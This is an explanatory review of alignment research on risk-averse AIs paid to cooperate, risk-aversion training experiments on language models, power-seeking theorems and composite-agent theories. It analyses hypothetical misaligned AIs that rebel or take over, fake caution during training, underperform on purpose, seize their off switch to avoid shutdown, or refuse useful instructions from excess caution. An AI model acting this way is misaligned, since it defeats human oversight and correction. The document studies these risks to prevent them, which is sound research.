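A risk-averse AI of this kind is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, so it never prefers a coin flip between two outcomes to getting either one for certain, as Garrabrant's geometric agents can. It also lacks the preference gaps that Thornley's shutdown proposal relies on. The risk-aversion proposal allows for the possibility that capable AIs may maximize expected utility, and aims to give them utility functions that leave them little reason to gamble.

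### What it costs to outbid a rebellion

Suppose a misaligned AI thinks that if it rebels, it has an even chance of winning the universe or ending up with nothing. If the AI is risk-neutral, rebelling is worth half the universe to it, so people would have to offer more than half to secure its cooperation. If it thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that people will keep their promise, they would have to offer about 98 percent. An offer that large would give the AI the means to seize the rest, and the AI might not believe it anyway.

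Thornley and MacAskill use this utility function as their main example:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments. The function starts at 0 and approaches 1 without ever reaching it. A wealth of $100 gives 0.63, $500 gives 0.993, and the whole universe gives practically 1. The rebellion is therefore worth 0.5, and a payment of x dollars that the AI has a 51 percent chance of receiving is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). The two are equal when

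x = 100 × ln(0.51 / 0.01) ≈ 393.2

So $394 is enough to make the AI cooperate. In general, if p is the AI's probability of being paid and q is its probability of a successful rebellion, the payment must exceed 100 × ln(p / (p − q)). If p is no higher than q, no payment is enough.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay | Risk-neutral AI needs more than | Risk-averse AI needs about |
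|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 20% of the universe | $22 |
| 50% | 100% | 50% of the universe | $70 |
| 50% | 51% | 98% of the universe | $394 |
| 90% | 95% | 95% of the universe | $295 |
| 99% | 95% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

The $394 covers all future payments together. If the AI discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the $394 amounts to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill would pay tens, hundreds or even thousands of times more, in case developers misjudge the AI's risk aversion or its trust in them. They would also pay every running copy of the AI separately, since one copy may not care what another receives.

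The function doesn't have to be this sharply curved. With 0.000001 in place of 0.01, the AI is nearly risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, and buying its cooperation in the same situation costs $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which could still be cheap for a day's work by a superintelligent AI. If the function is too sharply curved, though, the AI may prefer to steal a small sum. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success. The AI in the main example cooperates, but one whose function has 0.1 in place of 0.01 steals the $10.

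### Why not use a logarithm?

Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so a chance at a large enough prize can outweigh any given payment. Suppose a takeover has an even chance of success, the universe is worth 10⁴⁰ dollars, and failure leaves the AI with $1. The geometric average of this gamble is 10²⁰ dollars, roughly a million times the world's yearly output, and the AI would reject any smaller guaranteed payment.

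The utility function in *Risk-Averse AIs* has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), so the AI's choices between gambles don't depend on how much money it already has. It won't take bigger risks as its savings grow, and trainers can tell whether it chose correctly without knowing how rich it thinks it is.

The CARA agent also stays cautious when a gamble is repeated. An AI with $10 and logarithmic utility prefers a certain $40 to one coin flip for $100. If it faces that choice a hundred times, however, it prefers to flip every time, because it will probably win around $5,000 instead of a certain $4,000. Many copies of one AI could reason the same way about a risk that each of them faces. The CARA agent values each flip at $38, so it values a hundred independent flips at $3,800 and takes the $4,000.

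A preference for a 51 percent chance of $394 over a 50 percent chance of the universe looks foolish to people, but it doesn't expose the AI to a money pump. A sophisticated AI therefore has less reason to abandon its risk aversion on reflection.

### Training on small gambles

Trainers can calculate the right choice in any gamble with known odds, which is much easier than judging whether an AI has followed a complicated instruction. In one method that Thornley and MacAskill suggest, trainers offer the AI a choice such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, train it to choose the option with the higher expected utility, and then actually pay out.

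Another method pays the AI during its ordinary training, according to the reward it earns. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the developer pays nothing for 0, $60 for 0.5 and $230 for 1. A certain reward of 0.5 has the same average as an even chance of 0 or 1, so training favours neither. The AI should therefore learn to value a certain $60 the same as an even chance of $230 or nothing, as the CARA function does. The AI learns nothing about risk if the reward has only two possible values, because any AI would then try to make the higher one more likely.

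Thornley and MacAskill want the payments to be real because an AI could learn to be risk-averse about points that buy nothing and still gamble everything for paperclips. Money can buy paperclips, so a rational AI that wants as many paperclips as possible on average, and knows what money will buy, is roughly risk-neutral about money. They therefore conjecture that training it to be risk-averse about money should change what it wants, unless the training makes it irrational or mistaken, which would hurt its performance elsewhere.

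We can't safely train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so its caution has to carry over from small gambles to an enormous one. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small language model. They trained it on hypothetical choices with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In the test, the model chose between a safe option called Cooperate, with a better chance of a smaller prize, and a risky option called Rebel, with a worse chance of a vast prize.

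| Training method | Chose Cooperate at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating worked risk-averse answers | about 70% |
| The same, with some questions where the best options tie | about 70% |
| Learning to prefer risk-averse answers in pairs of answers | 52% |
| Adding a steering signal to the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

The researchers found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen and in models from Google and Meta. The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. An earlier abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gave 65, 67 and 46 percent for the first three methods, and reported that steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama.

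A rate of 70 percent is a large improvement on 2 percent, but a failsafe against takeover needs to work nearly every time. If a model made ten such choices independently, it would choose the safe option all ten times in only 3 percent of cases. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the method isn't reliable enough yet, and they call reaching the necessary consistency an open problem.

The researchers also trained a reward model, which ranked risk-averse reasoning above reckless or overcautious reasoning 99.6 percent of the time. Recognizing good reasoning is easier than producing it, but a model this accurate could supply the reward for further training.

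### Describing a character instead

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, again including Thornley, tried training a model without example gambles in the test's format. They wrote short "constitutions" of first-person statements, such as one saying that the model is risk-averse about the resources it controls. A copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt acted as the teacher, and the student learned to answer like it on open-ended questions about personal finance, research budgets and other decisions. None of these questions listed options with numerical odds.

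On the original kind of test, this approach did about as well as the earlier methods. The researchers then changed the format by placing the choice inside a larger task, requiring the model to act through a software tool, replacing the odds with words such as "likely", or asking it to divide a budget freely. On these tests, the best students from two Qwen models chose correctly 90 and 95 percent of the time on average, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained by the earlier methods, which often reverted to the format of their training answers and bet the whole budget on the gamble. On two Gemma models, however, the earlier methods did as well or better. The Qwen figures are also for the best of twelve constitutions, so they may overstate how well the approach works.

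Rules for particular situations worked less well than statements about what kind of agent the model is, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. The larger Gemma student was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. Part of the proposal is to pay AIs years later for work that people can't yet judge, and an AI that cares less about the future would need a larger promised payment.

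### Would it work on a more capable AI?

Qwen3-8B was answering questions about imaginary money and had no chance of a takeover. A much more capable AI might recognize that it is being trained, choose the $40 every time, and rebel when it had a real opportunity. Thornley and MacAskill concede that risk-aversion training will fail if the AI is already ambitious and deceptive during training and has a real chance of takeover.

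They reply that an AI can probably learn risk aversion before it is able to deceive anyone, and cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose risk-averse options. They also argue that developers have room for error, since an AI with the wrong goal is still manageable if it is risk-averse enough. But if a few examples can instill risk aversion, later training might remove it just as easily. Developers could test for that, and for caution at stakes well above those used in training, but no safe test includes a real takeover opportunity.

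Even a perfectly risk-averse AI will rebel if it is nearly certain to win. If the AI is sure of being paid $800, it will rebel only when it puts its chance of success above 99.97 percent. If it thinks it has only a 95 percent chance of being paid, it will rebel when it puts its chance of success above about 95 percent. Thornley and MacAskill expect weaker AIs to come first, including early versions of the same AI that must consider that an apparent opportunity to rebel might be a test. People could pay these AIs to reveal their real goals or help align their successors.

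### Trusting the payment

A deal can work only to the extent that the AI trusts the offer, so people would need to establish that trust before the AI had a serious chance of rebelling. Developers control almost everything an AI sees, and both developers and users are likely to make fake offers in tests. An AI might also doubt that anyone will honour a promise after society has changed radically.

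Thornley and MacAskill argue that developers should make their offers credible by actually paying AIs, from training onwards, and building up a record that AIs can verify. Small payments help because an AI will know that developers can easily afford them. Companies could also avoid making fake offers through certain channels, or set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AIs. Governments could go further and let AIs own property and sign contracts.

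Outsiders might also try to buy the AI's services. If the AI gives the developer a 51 percent chance of paying $394 and an outsider at most a 50 percent chance of paying anything, it will stay with the developer however much the outsider offers. But if the AI instead gave the outsider a 52 percent chance of paying, an offer of $396 from the outsider would beat any sum the developer could offer. The developer therefore has to remain the bidder the AI trusts most to pay, because it can't make up for lost trust by offering more money.

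### Losing the warning signs

One critic of the proposal argued that people might prefer AIs that take risks. A reckless AI might attempt a takeover with little chance of success and get caught, while a cautious one might wait until it was strong enough to win. The failed attempt would give the world clear evidence of danger.

Thornley replied that waiting for such attempts is dangerous, because an attempt would have to get quite far to be convincing, and some might succeed. People could also explain away a failed attempt as a malfunction or a misunderstanding. A risk-averse AI could instead reveal its goals for a payment. For example, someone could give it money with instructions to donate it to a particular charity, and promise that disobeying will have no consequences. If the AI spends the money on something else, it has shown that it doesn't simply follow instructions.

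The critic still thought that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than a model that accepted a deal in a laboratory. Even so, he would probably choose risk-averse AIs over risk-neutral ones, perhaps keeping some risk-neutral ones for experiments. He also worried that developers who found a model taking deals would retrain it until it stopped, which might select for worse motives, and that a cautious schemer might be too wary to accept any deal. Thornley's reply depends on developers wanting to know about the misalignment and acting on it, and no payment to the AI can guarantee that.

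### Work that needs risk

Businesses, researchers and governments often need to take worthwhile risks. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness already makes models more risk-averse. They warn that this can discourage valuable risk-taking. Qwen3-8B cooperated 2 percent of the time, which suggests that the caution models pick up from ordinary training may not be nearly enough for the deals described here, so developers would have to add more.

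Thornley and MacAskill respond that the AI needs to be risk-averse only about its own money. Hedge funds face the same problem with their traders, and they design bonuses that encourage risks with the fund's money. Suppose an AI can earn its user $400,000 for certain or take an even chance of $1 million. If it gets a commission of 0.1 percent, it chooses the certain $400,000, because a sure $400 has a utility of 0.98 for it and an even chance of $1,000 has an expected utility of only 0.50. If the user instead pays it $22 for a profit of $400,000 and $69 for $1 million, the certain option has a utility of 0.20 and the gamble 0.25, so it takes the gamble. This works only if the AI's caution doesn't extend directly to the user's money, but in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the caution partly did.

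Payment could also motivate a misaligned AI to do good work instead of deliberately underperforming. Suppose solving a safety problem would cut the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 49 percent. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2 percent of the universe for solving it, while the risk-averse AI they model would accept $1.99.

Alignment research is harder to buy because people can't easily tell good work from bad. Audits and delayed payments help. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 90 percent chance of being paid for work that passes, and audits catch bad work 30 percent of the time. If the payment is large enough, the AI does good work unless it thinks bad work has more than about a 73 percent chance of leading to a successful takeover. If audits never catch bad work and nobody judges it later, the AI has no reason to do the work well.

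An AI that is risk-averse about the state of the world, and not only about its own money, would be harder to use. Under the CARA function with a coefficient of 0.01, a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000 outweighs a near-certainty of gaining the universe. An AI that cared only about human welfare in this way might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because following it slightly raised the chance of a terrible future. Paying the AI makes refusal less likely, because it could spend the money on softening a catastrophe. If it is at least 90 percent sure that it could do so, it will tolerate about a tenfold increase in the risk. But some useful instructions could raise a tiny risk a thousandfold, so Thornley and MacAskill advise against combining CARA with a goal of maximizing welfare without constraints. They prefer to combine it with a goal of following instructions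 within set limits, because disobedience is then one of the outcomes the AI most wants to avoid.

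## Do composite and bargaining agents still seek power?

A risk-averse AI may prefer a deal to a takeover, but it still wants something in return. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. This claim doesn't depend on the coherence arguments for expected-utility maximization, because money and computing power are also useful to agents that don't maximize expected utility.

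### Which agents the theorems cover

Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, and in four of them the best ending is a fruit, which he can reach only by staying alive. Alexander Turner and colleagues generalized this in 2021, proving that for agents that maximize reward, states with more options are better under most ways of shuffling the rewards, as Thorstad explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Since shutdown leaves an agent only one option, avoiding it is better under most shufflings. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

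An agent doesn't have to be a maximizer to tend to seek power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, call a way of making decisions retargetable if, whenever its goals lead it to the smaller set of outcomes, some reshuffling of those goals would lead it to the larger set. They prove that goals leading to the larger set are then at least as common as goals leading to the smaller one. The result covers satisficers, agents that take the best of several random draws, and even agents that always pick the worst option. In the Pac-Man example, a satisficer that picks at random among endings worth at least 3 survives two-thirds of the time, averaged over the six assignments, the same as a maximizer.

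The theorem also covers quantilizers that initially weight all options equally, but not those whose trusted behaviour rarely includes seizing power, or agents that do the same thing whatever their goals. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will produce more retargetable agents, since developers want systems they can direct to many tasks.

These theorems describe where agents tend to end up, but not how hard they would try to get there. An agent that ignores its goals and picks an ending at random also survives two-thirds of the time. Thorstad shows that the counting depends heavily on how the model divides up outcomes. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that the AI can never leave and where it can only count sheep. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour Dreamland over staying active. If a sensible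 agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as alike, counting states doesn't predict whether it will prefer Dreamland or whether it will resist shutdown.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) analyses power-seeking without counting states. It considers an expected-utility maximizer whose goals are unknown and which is as likely to favour one outcome as another. If one choice leaves open every lottery over outcomes that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the choice expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even accept a small risk to do so. Survival roughly fits this pattern, since a living agent could do nothing and so produce whatever would have happened without it.

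The proof starts from the fact that adding options can't make the best one worse. This is also true for Garrabrant's geometric agents if they choose a complete plan and stick to it, but it can fail if they reconsider. Alice and Bob, who chose Atlanta as their back-up in case Bob's job in California fell through, gave that plan a score of 0.64. If they knew they would choose again after losing the job, they would expect to end up in Boston, for a score of 0.61. They would then be better off if Boston weren't available.

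Thornley's neutral agents won't give anything up to survive longer, but they will want extra computing power if it helps them regardless of when shutdown comes.

Thorstad argues that even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent won't necessarily pursue it, let alone to the point of catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. This is a reason to hope that an AI with several values would be restrained, if at least one of those values opposes the harm.

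### When every member wants more

Neither theorem covers a veto committee, because the committee treats the status quo differently from every other outcome. Suppose the farm AI from earlier sections must first take over the valley's water supply to reach any outcome other than the status quo. Each member ranks the outcomes in its own random order, and the AI takes the water if there is an outcome that every member ranks above the status quo. The table shows how often it leaves the water alone.

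| Outcomes that require the water | One member | Two members | Three members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 61% | 79% |
| 10 | 9% | 27% | 49% |
| 100 | 1% | 5% | 14% |

A committee of two usually keeps the status quo when there are only two alternatives, so the result for retargetable agents doesn't hold for it. But with more options, a committee's members are more likely to find one they all prefer to the status quo, and a capable AI will think of many. Real members also won't rank the options at random if water is useful to all of them.

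Suppose taking control of a town's water would raise the crops member's score by 5 and the wildlife member's by 2. Both approve, and neither cares about the town. A designer could add a third member that wants the town to keep control of its water. It would lose 3 if the AI took over, so it vetoes the plan. But if this member also cares about the town's income, the crops member can offer the town part of the harvest. If that lowers the crops member's score by 2 and raises the town member's by 4, all three gain overall, and the takeover goes ahead. *Why Not Subagents?* predicts that members will make contracts with each other, and such contracts could win over a member that would otherwise veto a takeover.

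A member that only wants the AI to control as little as possible is harder to win over, but the others could still offer it a gamble. If the AI now controls 10 units of resources, the member would accept a plan with a 90 percent chance of reducing that to 0 and a 10 percent chance of raising it to 95, because the average falls to 9.5. The designer could rule out this gamble by having the member minimize the chance that the AI ever controls more than 10 units. Someone would still have to define control well enough to include indirect influence, such as influence over a town that does whatever the AI advises.

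Members may also block each other from gaining power. Suppose John and David have a cheese pizza, which both rate 0, and can swap it only for mushroom, which David rates 1 and John rates 2. Someone offers to add anchovy to the menu, which David rates 3 and John rates 1. If the friends accept whichever swap comes up first, and both swaps are equally likely to come up first, David's average rating rises from 1 to 2 but John's falls from 2 to 1.5. John would therefore veto adding anchovy. Making anchovy less likely doesn't help, because any chance of it makes him worse off.

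A committee doesn't always want more options, even when each member acting alone would. Money and computing power are more likely to win unanimous approval, because the members can divide them in advance. These examples are calculations about idealized members, not results from trained AIs.

### Strengthening a fallback point

Bargaining can give an agent a reason to seek power that it never intends to use. Suppose two equal bargainers divide one unit of some resource, and each values its share in proportion to its size. Nash's rule gives each of them its fallback plus half of whatever remains:

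share = own fallback + (1 − own fallback − other's fallback) / 2

If both fallbacks are 0, each gets 0.5. If one bargainer raises its fallback to 0.2 before talks begin, its share rises to 0.6. It gains if it gives up less than 0.1 to do this, even though it never uses the fallback.

An agent gains as much by weakening the other side's fallback as by improving its own. An agent with a fallback of 0 gets 0.4 when the other side's fallback is 0.2, and 0.5 if it can destroy that fallback. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power means taking it away from others. It does in this case, because the agent's share grows whenever the other side's fallback shrinks.

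Now suppose each agent can give up 0.05 to raise its fallback from 0 to 0.2. The table shows what an agent ends up with after subtracting anything it gave up.

| | Other doesn't invest | Other invests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent doesn't invest | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Agent invests | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Each agent does better by investing, whatever the other does, so both invest and end up with 0.45 instead of 0.5. This result follows from Nash's rule, but it doesn't show whether trained AIs would bargain this way.

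Anyone who receives a share in a bargain has an incentive to strengthen their fallback. An AI that only works out a fair division between Alice and Bob lacks this incentive, although Alice and Bob have it. Subagents that divide an AI's resources among themselves also have it, as does an AI that bargains with people on its own behalf.

An AI that maximizes the product of its principals' gains has a different reason to gather resources. If both fallbacks are 0, doubling the amount that Alice and Bob can share doubles each person's gain and quadruples the product. The gains of people outside the bargain aren't part of the product, so the AI has no reason to avoid taking resources from them. Including them in the bargain, with what they have now as their fallback, would rule out plans that leave them worse off.

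Designers could remove the incentive to invest by fixing the fallbacks in advance. For example, the fallback could be what each party had on a date before talks were possible, or the result of a set calculation, as in Geometric UDT. But an agreement based on a fixed fallback needs enforcing, because a party that later becomes strong enough to take everything can do better by breaking it.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, acquisitive AI that is stronger than humans and chooses between trading with them and stealing from them. If people can move between rival AIs, unlimited theft drives them away and reduces the AI's future income. If they can't leave, the AI takes some of what they produce but not all of it. People can also threaten to produce only enough to live on, which makes theft unprofitable.

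These threats give the weaker side a fallback only while the AI wants what people produce. An AI that learns to replace human labour becomes less vulnerable to them, so the motive to improve its bargaining position applies here too. People who rely on this protection would need to watch for AI learning to replace their labour, as well as for open theft.

### Seeking control in order to be safe

An AI has less to gain from expanding if its objective gives diminishing value to extra resources. Under the main utility function in *Risk-Averse AIs*, an AI with $500 already has 99.3 percent of the utility it could get. It would gain almost nothing from owning the universe, but it could lose nearly all of that utility if somebody took the $500.

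Tarsney describes how agents can want different kinds of power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One choice lets an agent eliminate any outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any outcome to one-half, leaving each of the others at one-sixth. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers to eliminate the bad one, because the other choice leaves a one-sixth chance of it. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers to raise that outcome's chance to one-half, because eliminating another outcome would raise it only to one-third.

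Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Agents he calls "easy to please" mainly want protection against their worst outcomes. A risk-averse AI with enough money is one example.

Ruin-averse agents have an even stronger motive for security. Suppose an AI counts being switched off as ruin, with a score of 10⁻⁴⁰, and maximizes the geometric average over chance outcomes. It can carry on as before, expand its operations, or spend resources on taking control of its off switch:

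| Plan | Score if it avoids ruin | Chance of ruin | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 1% | 99 | 38 |
| Expand | 200 | 2% | 196 | 29 |
| Control the off switch | 70 | 0.5% | 70 | 43 |

An agent maximizing the ordinary average expands, while the ruin-averse agent turns down the chance to double its score. The ruin-averse agent does give up 30 percent of its score to halve its chance of being switched off, and would give up as much as 38 percent, while the average-maximizing agent would give up only half a percent. This result depends on the objective counting shutdown as ruin. If it doesn't, this motive for resisting shutdown disappears, though the AI may still want to control other things that threaten it.

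One critic of the risk-aversion proposal objected that an optimizer trained to avoid risk will concentrate its effort on avoiding risk. The critic argued that changing the shape of the AI's utility function doesn't reduce how much it optimizes, so it is still a maximizer. A defender agreed that it is a maximizer but replied that it would prefer a modest, nearly certain reduction in risk to a gamble on eliminating risk altogether.

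A calculation with the main utility function partly supports this reply. Suppose the AI has $400 and a 5 percent chance of losing it all, which gives it an expected utility of 0.933. It can spend $100 on protection that cuts the risk to 1 percent, which raises its expected utility to 0.941. It can also attempt a takeover that gives it everything if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With a 90 percent chance of success, the takeover has an expected utility of 0.90, so the AI buys the protection. If the chance of success is above about 94 percent, the AI chooses the takeover, so the reply fails when taking control becomes the safer option.

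The critic also doubted that trained caution would apply to the risks people have in mind, because almost every step in an AI's reasoning involves uncertainty and the AI may not divide the world into risks as people do. The defender answered that the calculations depend only on the probabilities the AI itself assigns, whatever it values. That is true of an AI that already has the intended utility function, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. The two did not reach agreement.

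*Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that risk aversion is plausibly a large part of why humans rarely try to take over the world. Thorstad adds that most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing in itself. If only risk holds an AI back, nothing will restrain it once a takeover becomes safe, but an AI that dislikes dominating people would still have a reason to refuse.

Experiments haven't yet tested the security motive directly. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, rebelling was the riskier option, so a model that cooperated might still rebel if that were the safer way to keep what it has. Researchers could test this by offering a risk-averse model a choice between relying on a promise that people might break and taking control of the payment system, which would be less risky.

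## Do researchers think this work will help alignment?

Researchers who study composite agents have different goals. Thornley wants a training method that stops an AI from resisting shutdown, and he can test it on models. Richard Ngo and Jan Kulveit want a new theory of what an agent is, which they think alignment needs. Most of the debate over whether the research is worth doing is about this larger goal.

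### The case for a new theory

Ngo wants a scale-free theory, one that describes a person's conflicting drives, the person, a company and a country in the same terms. He thinks expected utility theory can't provide it, partly because it separates goals from beliefs, although agents build both out of the same concepts. Ngo's *Coalitional agency* (2024) gives the example of a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get his soul into heaven. If he learned that souls and heaven don't exist but kept the goal fixed, he would act on ever more far-fetched scenarios in which they do. A sensible person would drop the goal or adapt it, for example into avoiding torture while alive.

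Ngo thinks this is handled better by active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a goal is a prediction that the agent makes true by acting. A hungry person predicts that she will soon be eating, then walks to the kitchen to make the prediction true. On this view, goals and beliefs can change together. One commenter pointed out that this definition also counts addictions and biases as goals. Ngo also criticizes active inference because it doesn't yet model goals that compete and bargain inside one agent.

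He therefore approaches the problem from both directions. Expected-utility maximizers who can't foresee every situation might bargain over a decision procedure, as with the divided cake. An active-inference agent might settle its internal conflicts with the prediction markets, auctions and votes described earlier. Ngo hypothesizes that ideal bargainers would often choose something close to the active-inference design. The group would then have beliefs (the market's prices) and goals (the result of the vote), so it would be the same kind of agent as its members.

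His main evidence is Critch's theorem, under which a principal gains influence when its predictions come true, much as a successful trader gains money. The theorem supports the market for beliefs but not the auctions or the votes, and Critch's machine still maximizes a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities.

Ngo hopes the theory will show how an AI's other goals might have enough bargaining power to stop it from becoming a maximizer of something simple and worthless. He also suggests that safety measures could help even if the AI can defeat them. A subagent that shares human aims might gain influence over the others because it could warn people about them, even if it never does. Both ideas assume that goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and keep their deals without enforcement. Ngo calls the picture speculative and vague.

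Kulveit leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, whose work he discussed with the podcast host Daniel Filan in Filan's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). In Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), written as a conversation with the language model Claude, he compares the subject to conflict and cooperation before game theory. People knew a lot about both from war, gambling and ethics, but few would have expected one branch of mathematics to cover them all. He sets three requirements for a similar theory of agents made of agents:

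- The whole and its parts are the same type of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails, because a contract isn't an agent.
- It can describe real situations, including conflict between levels and a whole that gains agency at its parts' expense.
- The objects have something like beliefs and goals.

Kulveit thinks such a theory would matter because an AI trained to be helpful and harmless may contain parts that pursue each aim. If the AI also helps prepare its own training data, how those parts resolve their conflicts will shape what it becomes. He would like a mathematical definition of what it means for a whole to treat its parts kindly.

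Garrabrant argues more narrowly that an agent may honour a fair bargain between its values even when that breaks the independence axiom. One reader called this the only compelling argument they had seen against a standard axiom. Garrabrant replied that he didn't have much solid theoretical grounding for his posts. He had held them back while he looked for some, then gave up and published because his community wanted guidance after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

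### Agents as pooled probabilities

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) present the most developed mathematics from Ngo's side in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and its utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose the logarithm because language models learn to predict text by maximizing log probability.

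Lee and colleagues combine subagents by taking a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities and rescaling the values to add up to one, which they call a logarithmic pool. The pool is another probability distribution, so the model meets Kulveit's first requirement. A subagent benefits if its average utility is higher when the pool chooses the outcome than when the subagent chooses alone.

Suppose the farm AI from earlier sections has a crops member and a wildlife member with equal weight. The crops member gives probability 0.9 to a mixed farm, 0.09 to a farm with only crops and 0.01 to one with only wetland. The wildlife member swaps the last two figures.

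| Who chooses | Mixed | Only crops | Only wetland | Each member's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member alone | 90% | 9% or 1% | 1% or 9% | −0.36 |
| Ordinary average of the two | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.45 |
| Logarithmic pool | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.32 |

The pool helps both members because it lowers the probability of any outcome that either considers very unlikely. The ordinary average is equivalent to letting a randomly chosen member decide, and Lee and colleagues prove that this can never benefit one member without harming another. Ngo had earlier suggested that subagents vote by random ballot, which gives each option a chance equal to its share of the vote. In this model, that helps only if members first make deals. If two members each value their own favourite at 1, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 0.8, each expects 0.5 when both vote for their favourites and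 0.8 when they agree to vote for the compromise.

With only two outcomes, even the logarithmic pool can't benefit both members. If one gives the first outcome a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.9, the pool gives it 0.79, which helps the first member and hurts the second. With three or more outcomes, every member can gain, but some sets of members can't all gain whatever their weights. A member that gains may contain subagents that lose.

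"Gain" has a peculiar meaning here, though. Lee and colleagues show that a member's gain is

gain = (member's randomness) − (pool's randomness) − (distance between pool and member)

where randomness means entropy and the distance is never negative. Nobody can gain unless the pool is more decisive than they are. The crops member would score −0.11 if it simply chose the mixed farm every time, better than any pool in the table. It does worse alone only because the model assumes that a lone agent picks outcomes at random according to its own probabilities. So the theorems don't show that a subagent able to maximize its utility would want to join.

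The paper's alignment result concerns the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to get the model to act hostile. The effect is named after a villainous counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. Lee and colleagues treat the good persona, Luigi, and its opposite, Waluigi, as subagents. Suppose each unit of Luigi's weight moves the model's behaviour one unit in a good direction, each unit of Waluigi's weight moves it one unit the other way, and a third persona has no effect. If trainers raise Luigi's weight by 0.10 but allow overall behaviour to shift by only 0.04, Waluigi's weight has to rise by about 0.06, taken from the third persona.

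That conclusion depends on how large a shift trainers allow. With a shift of 0.10, Waluigi need not grow at all, and a drop in a second good persona's weight can offset the change instead. Lee and colleagues also prove that, for the same small change to the model, deliberately bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it can reduce bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. Their proofs are approximations for small changes, and they present them as a theoretical baseline, not as a finding about any particular model. The logarithmic utility is also a better fit for models trained to predict text than for models later trained on other rewards.

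### Why others are unconvinced

The critic who said Alice and Bob's rule shouldn't count as a preference also objects to the word "rationality". Economists already have names for such rules, including Nash bargaining and proportional fairness, and the critic thinks the new label confuses people into rejecting the standard axioms. Developers can train an AI on the product of several rewards without taking a position on the axioms.

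Another reader looked for a case in which ordinary decision theory leads to multiplying on its own. Suppose a puzzle needs two pieces, and each of two subagents estimates the chance of finding its piece in a given place. If the chances are independent, the chance of finishing the puzzle is their product. This is a good reason to multiply, but it doesn't justify the coin flip, which breaks independence. If heads gives only the first piece and tails only the second, each subagent expects to find its piece half the time, but the puzzle never gets finished.

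A commenter on Ngo's theory argued that composition adds nothing, because an ordinary agent can choose to listen to others and can commit to following a coalition's recommendation before knowing what it is. Ngo compared this to saying that economists don't need the concept of a company because individuals could sign separate contracts. He argued that talking about a company's staff policy makes it easier to see things that are hard to see from individual contracts, such as political fights over the policy. The commenter agreed that coalitions can be worth describing but didn't want to define agents as coalitions. They mainly disagree about which description is more useful.

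Ngo's fiercest opponent on theory defended AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns by weighing every computable hypothesis about its environment. He understood Ngo's conference remarks to mean that agents consist of cooperating subagents, that robust agents must, and that AIXI is therefore irrelevant to understanding them. As counterexamples, he cited a basic chess engine, which searches ahead, scores positions with a fixed formula, and has no subagents, and a program that approximates AIXI, which learned a variety of games from scratch with a separate reward signal as its goal.

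He also thinks selection turns subagents into components. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms with specialized jobs, but they work together so closely that people mistake it for a single jellyfish. He thought machine learning supported his view too, since models that divide work among "experts" didn't seem worthwhile. That evidence is weaker now, because many leading language models use such a design, including gpt-oss-20b. Their use of it doesn't support Ngo much either, since the experts are blocks of computation with no evident goals of their own.

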